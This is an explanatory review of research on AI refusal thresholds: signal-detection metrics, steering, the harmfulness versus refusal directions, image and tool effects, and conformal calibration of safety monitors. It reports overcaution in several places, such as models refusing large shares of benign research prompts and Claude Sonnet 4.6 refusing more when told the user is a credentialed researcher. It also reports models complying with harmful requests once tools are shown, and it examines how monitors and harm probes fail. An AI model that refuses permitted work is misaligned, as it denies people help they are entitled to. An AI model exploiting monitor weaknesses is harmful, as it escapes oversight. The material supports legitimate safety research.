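| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of all 19 models but hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 had the highest J but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

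Unlike d', J changes when the threshold moves. In the worked example, where d' is always 2, J is 0.68 at a threshold of 1, 0.48 at 0 and 0.36 at 2.33. A lower threshold could therefore explain the fall in J between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which Weidener and colleagues call a calibration regression. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so lowering the threshold could only add false refusals. Opus 4.7 was clearly less useful for benign research, but its ability to tell the prompts apart may not have changed.

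Opus 4.5 has a higher d' than Grok, but its value of 3.3 depends on the correction for a refusal rate of 100%. If the researchers had tested ten times as many prompts and Opus had again refused every dual-use one, the same formula would have given about 4.0. When a model refuses every prompt in a group, the test can show that d' is high but can't measure it precisely.

Both measures also depend on which prompts count as harmful. Refusing a dual-use prompt isn't always correct, because a molecule that binds to a toxin could help neutralise it. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote another 15 prompts with explicitly harmful aims. When these replace the dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06.

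Weidener and colleagues also tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 of the test prompts. One told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone obtain harmful biological agents, and to refuse when in doubt. It raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%. A third of the test prompts were benign, so Nova Pro must have refused at least 60% of those even if it refused all the others. A forceful instruction can move a threshold much further than one would expect from Gupta and Tanwisuth's averages, but it can also cause many false refusals.

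The two Claude models in this test refused all borderline and dual-use prompts whatever the system prompt. Anthropic's servers returned most of these refusals as filtered content, which suggests that a filter outside the models caused them. If so, the operator's instructions had little influence over the filter's refusal threshold.

Reassuring the model about the user can even increase false refusals. When the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of the benign prompts, up from 41.7%. A helpline that tells a model its callers are clinicians should check that false refusals fall.

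### A fixed scale for readiness to act

Because c is measured from the midpoint between two groups of requests, it can change when the test changes, even if the model doesn't. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with FLIPACT, a test about whether to act rather than whether to refuse. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical problem and a tool, then asks whether using the tool is wise.

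A rule determines the answer. If v is how far the situation is from normal and m is the change the tool makes, the evidence for acting is

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

ΔU measures how much closer to normal the tool brings things, and the correct answer is "yes" when ΔU is above 0. For example, a very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier with m = 2 gives ΔU = 2, so the answer is "yes", while an industrial dehumidifier with m = −3 gives ΔU = −3, so the answer is "no". In a dangerously wet room, where v = 3, the correct answers are reversed, even though the model needs the same knowledge about the tools.

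Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope, a, measures sensitivity. The criterion, τ, is the value of ΔU at which the fitted chance of a "yes" is 50%. A positive τ means the model is too reluctant to act. Because the rule's boundary is always 0, τ can be compared across models.

With reasoning turned off, the researchers could measure τ well in 21 models, and 18 of those were too reluctant to act. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had τ values of 2.18 and −1.10, so size alone doesn't determine readiness to act. Some of the reluctance was only a preference for the word "no". When the researchers reversed the question and asked, for example, whether using the tool was a mistake, four of 16 models still mostly answered "no", which now meant they favoured acting.

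### Moving the criterion by steering

Dong and colleagues trained a probe on each model's own yes-or-no answers and added the probe's direction to the hidden states, to shift the model's threshold for acting without changing its weights. They tested five models on 600 examples from When2Call, which measures whether a model calls a software tool when it should. All five became more willing to act, though the effect was small or unreliable in two. Mistral Small's call rate rose from 37% to 55%, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points. Qwen3-8B made 7 more correct calls and 20 more mistaken ones.

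These results don't prove that steering doesn't change sensitivity, because the researchers considered only strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value. Better evidence comes from a further experiment in which they did change the weights, training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves and then measuring AUROC on five other tests. The criterion moved towards acting every time, while AUROC changed by at most about 0.01.

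In one of these tests, Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72 although its AUROC fell slightly, a false gain that came from unequal spreads.

Letting a model reason before it answers also leaves its weights unchanged. This significantly raised sensitivity in four models with no more than 4 billion weights, but in none of the larger ones. It significantly reduced reluctance to act in three of the larger models.

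### How far these results apply to refusal

Dong and colleagues did not test whether their interventions change responses to harmful requests. But in three of the steered models, more than two-thirds of the effect remained after they removed the refusal direction and two related directions from the steering vector. Readiness to use a tool therefore seems largely separate from readiness to answer a risky request. It also isn't a consistent trait across tool-use tests, since a model's τ on FLIPACT barely correlated with its criterion on When2Call.

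The measuring method would also be hard to copy for refusals, because the harmfulness of a request can't be calculated with a simple rule, as a humidifier's benefit to a dry room can. RefusalBench comes closest by changing only the target of a task, but people still have to decide which targets justify a refusal.

The finding that the right direction of adjustment depends on where a model starts probably does carry over. Always steering towards action lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and test. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and its accuracy on cases where it should hold back. When Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples to choose the direction and strength of steering for each test, with the option not to steer, balanced accuracy fell in only one combination. On tests with a fixed set of answers, adding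 a constant to the score of one answer token worked about as well as steering. An operator with access to token scores may therefore be able to adjust a model's readiness to act without changing its hidden states.

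## What happens to internal representations when the threshold moves

A model that refuses less after an adjustment may have become worse at detecting harm, or it may detect harm as well as before but refuse less often in response. The difference matters when methods are combined. For example, the poisons helpline might loosen its model's refusals and rely on a probe to catch the rare caller planning a murder, but the probe can work only if the hidden states still contain the evidence it needs.

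How much an adjustment can change the hidden states depends on where it acts:

- A cutoff outside the model acts on a score and leaves every hidden state as it was. A threshold on a refusal token also leaves the prompt's hidden states alone, and affects only the tokens that the model processes afterwards.
- An added prompt or image can change the hidden states only of tokens that come after it.
- Steering changes hidden states by design, so the question is whether the model's recognition of harm changes too.

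### What an adjustment can reach

The limit on prompts and images comes from the causal mask, a restriction in most chat models that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, then

h(i, l) = F(h(1, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1))

where F is the calculation that layer l performs. After the first layer, the state at token i depends only on tokens 1 to i, and the same is true after every later layer. A system prompt normally comes before the request, so it can change the hidden state of every word in the request. Text or an image that comes after the request can't change any of them.

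Steering by adding the same vector to every hidden state shifts all of a linear probe's scores by the same constant, just as it shifts all projections onto the refusal direction. The probe's AUROC at that layer therefore doesn't change, although its old cutoff may now misclassify many requests. Later layers are nonlinear, so the separation between the two classes of requests can still change there.

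Recognition of harm can mean that a model's internal representations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which researchers measure with a probe. It can also mean the model's verdict, such as its answer when asked whether a request could cause harm. Adjusting the refusal threshold can change the verdict and leave the separation intact.

### Safety prompts

An early study of this question looked at safety prompts, which are system prompts that tell a model to avoid harm. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, considered two hypotheses about why these prompts increase refusals:

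- Models can't distinguish harmful from harmless queries well, and safety prompts help them to do so.
- Models can already distinguish them but fail to refuse the harmful ones, and safety prompts make refusal more likely.

The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb. One pair asked how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They gave the questions to eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters, without a safety prompt and with each of three different safety prompts. They then plotted the final-layer hidden states of the last input token along the two directions in which these states varied most.

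In the models' internal representations, a straight line separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones even without a safety prompt. All three safety prompts moved both kinds of question in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refused more, without noticeably widening the gap between them. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the prompts made refusal more likely but did not clearly improve recognition of harmful questions.

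The prompt affected the two models' refusals differently. Llama 2's official safety prompt raised Llama 2's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%, and the model already refused all the harmful ones without it. Under the same prompt, Orca 2's compliance with harmful questions fell from 54% to 2%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 4%. Orca 2's figures imply that d' rose from about 2.5 to 3.7, so the prompt did more than move a threshold. Orca 2's recognition of harmful questions may not have improved, however, because its hidden states already separated them from harmless ones. The prompt may have led the model to use information it had not been using.

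The exact size of the rise is uncertain because one of the rates was zero and Zheng and colleagues counted refusals differently for the two kinds of question. The rise doesn't contradict Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that prompts had little average effect on d', since they tested newer models.

The evidence about hidden states also has a weakness, because the researchers judged the gap by eye and had excluded any harmless question that GPT-3.5 refused. The remaining questions were easy to tell apart, which left little room for a prompt to help. It is harder to tell whether a question is harmful when a caller asks the helpline for a lethal dose.

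Zheng and colleagues then trained a better safety prompt while keeping the model frozen. Their method, DRO, replaces the prompt's words with adjustable vectors and trains these to move the model's representations of harmful queries towards refusal and those of harmless queries away from it. The training objective also preserves the information that distinguishes harmful queries from harmless ones. Starting from Llama 2's safety prompt, DRO cut compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench from 10.3% to 1.4%.

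### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

A model's assessment of a request and its decision to refuse may be mixed together in the hidden state at the last input token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate them by also reading the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction. The template tokens that close the user's turn lie between these two positions. The researchers had noticed that removing these tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions.

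The model's mistakes were the most informative cases. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last instruction token, the hidden states of harmful instructions the model had answered were closer to those of other harmful instructions, and the hidden states of harmless instructions it had refused were closer to those of other harmless ones. At the last input token, the hidden states grouped by whether the model refused. A longer write-up of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation, that the last input token still encodes harmfulness and the model misjudged these instructions.

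Steering can help decide between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last input token. In Llama 2, the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions.

The researchers then asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

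| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract harmfulness | No |
| Make a bomb | Add refusal | No |

The harmfulness direction clearly affected the verdict, since adding or subtracting it reversed the answer. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that refusal steering generally does not change the verdict, because the model still called the cake harmless. That conclusion is less secure, because the same steering changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction may therefore promote the word "No", whatever the model's verdict. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accepted that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words directly. Having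 the model choose between neutral answers, such as A and B, would be a better test.

When a model fails to refuse a harmful prompt, its hidden states can still encode that the prompt is harmful, and a detector can use this information. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, from the groups of hidden states at the last instruction token. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

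Measuring harm at the last instruction token can be misleading. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) calculated a harm direction at that token for models from 75 training runs. In 71 of the runs, which token ended the instruction explained the scores along this direction. A detector that uses such a direction might therefore respond partly to a full stop or question mark. This doesn't invalidate the steering results, but anyone who uses such a detector should vary how the test requests end.

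In a rival account, refusal depends directly on a threshold of perceived harm. In *Refusal Is More Than A Single Direction*, a small project mainly on Gemma 3 4B, Mann, Caspary and colleagues steered prompts along a harmfulness direction at different strengths. Each prompt switched abruptly from compliance to refusal, but the strength required varied greatly between prompts. On this account, jailbreaks succeed by making a request seem less harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without doing so, though both mechanisms could exist.

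### The choice of layer

The directions for harmfulness and refusal are more closely aligned in some layers than in others. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the two directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The similarity peaked around layer 12 and dropped between layers 20 and 28, and at layer 27 the directions were nearly at right angles. The paper reports a similar structure in five model families.

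Steering along the refusal direction also moves a hidden state along the harmfulness direction, by the steering distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.1, steering 10 units towards refusal also moves the state 1 unit towards harmfulness, but if it is 0.8, the state moves 8 units. An operator who wants to keep this side effect small would do better to steer in a late layer, where the cosine is smaller. But late layers may not be the best place to control refusal, since Wang and colleagues' best refusal vectors for the closely related Llama 3 8B were at layer 13.

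### A blank image

A blank image gives a model no new evidence about a request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues added a plain white image to every request in their two OR-Bench sets. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both off and on, for a total of 22 settings.

The image clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The table shows refusal rates without and with the image for some of the settings. A positive shift means the model refused more, so c fell by that amount.

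| Model | Threshold shift | Change in d' | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | −0.14 | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | +0.73 | −0.34 | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | +0.02 | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |
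| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | −0.95 | +0.36 | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% |

The threshold shift was larger than the change in d' in 16 of the 22 settings. In 11 settings d' did not clearly change, in 8 it fell and in 3 it rose. Pixtral is an important exception, because it answered many more harmful requests without refusing fewer harmless ones. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose or fell together in all 14 settings where both clearly changed.

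These results don't depend much on which model judges the answers. A second model's labels matched the first's on 95.3% of the answers and showed a clear shift in 18 settings.

Real photographs had much the same effect as the blank image. Across the 22 settings, the shift from a single photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the blank image. Changing the size or number of blank images never reversed the direction of a clear shift. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of 15 settings. In the other four, the extra length might explain the effect.

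Zhang and colleagues say their results disprove the conclusion of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that refusal depends primarily on the text. The image clearly matters, but refusal may still depend primarily on the text. In every setting, d' for text alone was larger than the shift from the blank image, so the difference between harmful and harmless wording mattered more than whether an image was present.

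### Four tests inside the models

In 19 settings of Zhang and colleagues' first internal test, the image came after the request, so the causal mask meant it could not have changed the hidden states of the request's tokens. The threshold still clearly moved in 14 of these settings, so the image must have acted through later positions, which include the image itself, the closing template tokens and the reply.

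Next, the researchers left the image in the input but stopped every later position from attending to it. If later tokens had been using information from the image, this should have reversed its effect. The table gives the refusal rates.

| Model | Requests | Text only | With image | With attention to image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL | Harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| MiMo-VL | Harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
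| LLaVA Clean | Harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA Clean | Harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA Mixed | Harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA Mixed | Harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL | Harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking attention removed all or part of the effect in four models. With only 100 requests, the change in Kimi-VL was too uncertain to count. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking it in any third of the first 27 layers reduced refusals, but blocking it in the last nine had no clear effect. The image therefore seems to influence the later positions well before the final layers.

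With the block in place, MiMo-VL refused 10 percentage points more harmless requests than with text alone, although the image could no longer influence the reply. The image still occupied space in the input and shifted the positions of later tokens. Either that shift or the block itself might explain the difference. In the two LLaVA models, the image came before the request, so the test can't show whether the image changed how the model processed the request or only the final decision.

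For the third test, the researchers measured the position along Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction at the last input token, before the model had written anything. They used text-only requests to estimate how this position related to refusal, then predicted refusals with the image. The prediction accounted for 56% of the observed change in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% in LLaVA Clean. In MiMo-VL, the predicted change had the right sign but was about twice as large as the observed change. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, the position hardly changed, even though refusals of harmless requests rose by 19 and 15 percentage points.

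Finally, Zhang and colleagues changed the hidden states directly in Qwen3-VL-8B. They calculated the average change that the image made at the last input token in layer 18 of 36. Adding this change to 100 harmless text-only requests increased refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from the same requests with the image reduced refusals from 81 to 64. Each difference is about half of the 37 refusals that the image added. A random vector of the same size changed refusals by only −5 and −2, and neither change was clear.

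Together, the tests suggest that in some models the image acts on the final decision to refuse. But Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the model's judgement of harm changes. When the image follows the request, a probe at the last instruction token must give the same harm score as before, but later tokens combine the request with the image, and the model's judgement of harm could change there. The average change in Qwen3-VL-8B could therefore include a change in perceived harm as well as in refusal.

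### Images that carry part of the request

Adding a related image to a request may make harm harder to recognise. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) used two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, to compare requests accompanied by related images with versions that replaced each image with a caption. Probes in the middle layers correctly classified about 90% of the text versions but only about 65% of the image versions.

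The images also made requests look safer. Probes trained on the text versions labelled about 95% of the safe requests with images and about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. Counting "unsafe" as a refusal gives a d' of about 1.1, compared with about 2.6 for a probe that gets 90% of each group right. Moving the threshold alone would not reduce d', and training new probes on requests with images raised accuracy only from about 60% to 65%.

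These results don't show how a blank image affects recognition of harm, because the images used here could contain part of the harmful request, such as a picture of a bomb with a question about making "this product". Zou and colleagues also measured hidden states at the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues found that they reflect refusal more than harm.

### Showing a model its tools

Access to tools, such as programs for sending email or running code, can also make a model refuse less. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests with and without tools. In one condition, the models could see the tools but were told to reply in ordinary prose. In another, they were told to carry out the request.

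The table gives refusal rates for the harmful requests and the AUROC for separating them from harmless requests along a harm direction. The AUROC is for the better of two directions, one calculated with tools and one without.

| Model | Refused, no tools | Refused, tools shown | Refused, told to act | AUROC, no tools | AUROC, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 79% | 54% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
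| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 81% | 30% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 72% | 61% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 64% | 45% | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 87% | 78% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 86% | 67% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 79% | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Showing the tools alone reduced refusals in all eight models and accounted for 23% to 62% of the full drop. Rodríguez and colleagues also tracked the hidden states along a refusal direction. Most of the hidden states' movement occurred once the tools were visible, before any instruction to use them.

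Harmful and harmless requests remained fairly easy to separate. The fall in AUROC is equivalent to a loss of about 0.2 to 0.5 in d', which is noticeable but too small to explain why Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 94% to 10%. The models also refused requests with the same score along the harm direction less often when told to act. Among the third of harmful requests that scored lowest for harm, the gap in refusal rates was between 43 and 98 percentage points. This looks like a higher refusal threshold with tools, although the exact threshold without tools is unknown in five models because it lay below every harmful request's score.

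The models also represented harm differently with tools. The harm directions with and without tools had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates from the same setting were almost identical. In the seven models where the researchers could test this clearly, different groups of neurons contributed to each direction. Chat templates usually put tool descriptions before the request, so the causal mask doesn't stop them from affecting the request's hidden states, the way it stops an image that comes after the request.

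Rodríguez and colleagues argue that tools change how recognised harm leads to refusal, not recognition itself. But they measured harm at the last input token, where their harm and refusal directions were closely aligned, so their harm score may contain some of the refusal signal. They also scored the two settings differently, using a judge to read ordinary replies and software to check whether the model had called the harmful tool.

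Another recent result suggests that information about harm can persist without leading to refusal. Recurrent-depth models pass their hidden states through the same layers several times, and an operator can save computation by running fewer of these loops. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 after one loop, but the refusal direction had not yet reached its final orientation. The model whose refusal direction was closest to its final orientation also lost the least refusal behaviour when it ran fewer loops.

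### Which adjustments leave recognition intact

Only an outside cutoff is certain to leave both the separation and the verdict intact. For the other adjustments, the evidence differs between the two:

| Adjustment | Separation of harmful and harmless requests | Model's verdict on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cutoff | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Blank image after the request | Unchanged at the request's tokens | Untested |
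| Safety prompt | No visible gain in eight older models | Untested |
| Tools | Somewhat weaker | Untested |
| Related image | Much weaker in two older models | Apparently shifts towards "safe" |
| Adding a refusal vector | Unchanged at that layer, unknown later | Uncertain |
| Adding a harmfulness vector | Unchanged at that layer, unknown later | Changes |

Steering towards compliance may also affect the model's internal judgment of whether a request is harmful. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that such steering moved the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones.

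Wang and colleagues' false-refusal vector needs particular care, because removing what makes a request sound risky could also remove evidence of danger. Their correction protects the refusal direction but not a separate harmfulness direction. Affine concept editing has a similar problem at the layer where it acts, because it erases any evidence of harm along the refusal direction.

An operator with access to hidden states can check for such losses using labelled requests from the intended deployment. The operator first applies the old probe to the adjusted model. If the probe's accuracy falls but its AUROC doesn't, a new cutoff may be enough. If AUROC falls too, the operator can train a new probe on the adjusted hidden states. If the new probe works well, that would suggest the information has moved to a different direction. Otherwise, the adjustment may have made harm harder to detect at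 that layer.

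## What a calibration set can guarantee

An operator can set a target error rate, as Anthropic did, instead of applying Elkan's cost rule. The operator then looks for a threshold that meets the target on a set of labelled examples, called the calibration set. The methods below choose the threshold once and do not update it as requests arrive.

### The plain quantile method

The simplest method is to score a set of harmless requests and set the threshold so that the target share scores above it. For a target of 1%, an operator with 1,000 harmless requests would leave ten above the threshold. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) sets a cutoff this way for a detector of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). *AERIC* (2026) uses a similar rule to monitor replies as a model writes them. With Qwen3-8B and a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor caught 77% of harmful calibration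 replies within 16 tokens. With a 10% limit, it caught 90%.

Ten requests are not many to base a threshold on. If the operator recalibrated the threshold on fresh samples of 1,000 requests, the true rate of false refusals would fall between about 0.6% and 1.7% for nine samples out of ten.

The rate would also be slightly too high on average. A thousand scores divide the scale into 1,001 gaps, and a new harmless request's score is equally likely to fall in any of them. If the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, 11 of the gaps are above it, so the average rate is 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. With 100 requests and one score above the threshold, the average is 2/101, almost twice the 1% target.

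*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound on the sampling error. For a target q and m harmless examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true false refusal rate ≤ q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

With 1,000 examples and δ = 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a 1% target guarantees only that the rate is below 4.9%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 15,000 examples. The bound is this loose partly because it holds for every possible threshold at once.

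### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct the average with a small change to the count. Their method can limit either kind of error. To limit false compliances, an operator would follow these steps:

1. Collect and score n harmful requests like those the system will receive.
2. For each possible threshold, give a request a loss of 1 if the system would answer it and 0 if the system would refuse. Raising the threshold loosens it, which can turn refusals into answers but never the reverse, so the total loss can only grow.
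3. Keep the thresholds for which (sum of losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the target rate.
4. Use the loosest of these.

Suppose α is 1%. With 99 examples, the rule allows no errors, because (0 + 1)/100 is already 1%. With 999 examples, it allows nine. With fewer than 99, even a threshold with no errors fails, and the operator can meet the target only by refusing everything. RISA's conformal calibration used 175 prompts, which is too few to support any target below about 0.6%.

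To limit false refusals, the operator would use harmless requests and choose the lowest threshold that passes.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next request, which the operator hasn't seen. Someone who could see all n + 1 requests could choose the loosest threshold that makes errors on at most a share α of them. If the next request is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its chance of being an error under that threshold is at most α. The operator counts the next request as an error in advance, so the operator's threshold is never looser than that one. A stricter threshold can't add errors, so the limit still holds.

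That last step fails if a stricter setting can produce more errors, as happened with Qi and colleagues' decoding method. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the error rate can then exceed the target by almost any amount. To correct for this, they count a request as an error at one setting if it is an error at that setting or any stricter one, but this helps only when stricter settings rarely introduce new errors. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to procedures whose chosen setting changes little when one example is added or removed.

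### Exchangeability

The argument holds only if the new request is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. This is true when the requests are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from the same traffic are exchangeable. A threshold calibrated on a public set of harmful prompts would carry no guarantee for calls to a poisons helpline, because the prompts and the calls are not exchangeable with each other.

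Related examples are also a problem. Ten messages from one caller may contain little more information than one, but the formula would count them as ten examples. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which calibrates when a model should submit an answer, treats each family of related problems as a single example. A helpline could similarly treat all the messages from one caller as a single example.

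### An average over calibration sets

Even when requests are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the distribution of the true error rate across those sets. If the operator has 999 examples and the rule allows nine errors, the rate averages 1%, but it exceeds 1% for 46% of calibration sets and 1.5% for roughly one in fifteen. With 99 examples and no errors allowed, the rate also averages 1%, but it exceeds 3% for about one set in twenty.

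Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. In their illustration, with a target rate of 10%, the true rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. With a target of 1%, the same number of examples leaves a much larger error relative to the target.

Results on medical images show the same pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks growths in images of the gut, aiming to miss no more than 10% of the affected area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. The average met the target, but many individual splits exceeded it.

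### A guarantee for most calibration sets

An operator deploys one threshold from one calibration set, so a guarantee that holds only on average across calibration sets may not be enough. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) provides the stronger guarantee that the true error rate will be within the target for all but a chosen fraction δ of calibration sets. The operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then uses the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target.

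The table shows how many errors each method allows when the target is 1% and δ is 10%. The last column uses the exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no errors.

| Calibration examples | Plain quantile | Conformal risk control | High-probability version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Refuse everything | Refuse everything |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | Refuse everything |
| 300 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
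| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 86 |

The high-probability version needs at least 230 examples before it can accept any threshold. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, would need more than 11,500. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) use the exact bound to decide when a simple model can replace a complex one. They point out that a guarantee that holds on average can still be violated often in individual deployments. With no errors in 300 examples, they can be 90% confident that the true error rate is below 0.76%.

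The stronger guarantee leads to more false refusals. In the worked example, where d' is 2, limiting false compliances to 1% means refusing about 63% of harmless requests. With 1,000 calibration examples, the high-probability version would typically refuse about 70%. Either rate would be too high for most products, and a larger calibration set wouldn't help much because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap too heavily.

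### Monitoring replies as they unfold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both versions on a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a threshold. They calibrated it to limit false alarms, and counted an alarm at any point in a safe reply or conversation as an error, so the calibration allowed for repeated checks. The tests covered three kinds of data:

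- In solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B, a separate model scored each step.
- In FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the score came from a small model trained on similar data to detect harm token by token.
- In conversations where people had tried to get harmful replies from a model, the score came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

With targets from 5% to 50%, both versions kept average false alarms within the target on all the data. How many unsafe replies they caught depended on the score. They caught nearly all of them on FineHarm, but fewer than 80% with Llama Guard, even at the loosest targets. In mathematics, with a false-alarm target of about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions using the separate model's scores, but only about half using Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation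 to obtain.

Conformal risk control caught more wrong solutions than the high-probability version, as expected from its looser threshold. Both typically raised the alarm about halfway through the solution. Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated the monitor to limit missed errors instead of false alarms. Missed errors stayed within each target, but the strictest targets caused many false alarms.

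The lowest target tested, 5%, is 50 times Anthropic's target of 0.1%. Meeting the 0.1% target with this method would require at least 999 safe examples, and the monitor would have to raise no false alarms on them.

### Scores with few distinct values

Asking a chat model for a probability of harm is an easy way to get a score, but the model tends to give round numbers. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on phishing and spam filters. The researchers also trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, for the task. They set a 1% false-positive target and compared an ordinary cutoff, chosen on a validation set, with a conformal cutoff chosen from 2,000 legitimate emails.

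| Model | Distinct scores | False positives, ordinary | False positives, conformal | Unwanted email caught, ordinary | Unwanted email caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

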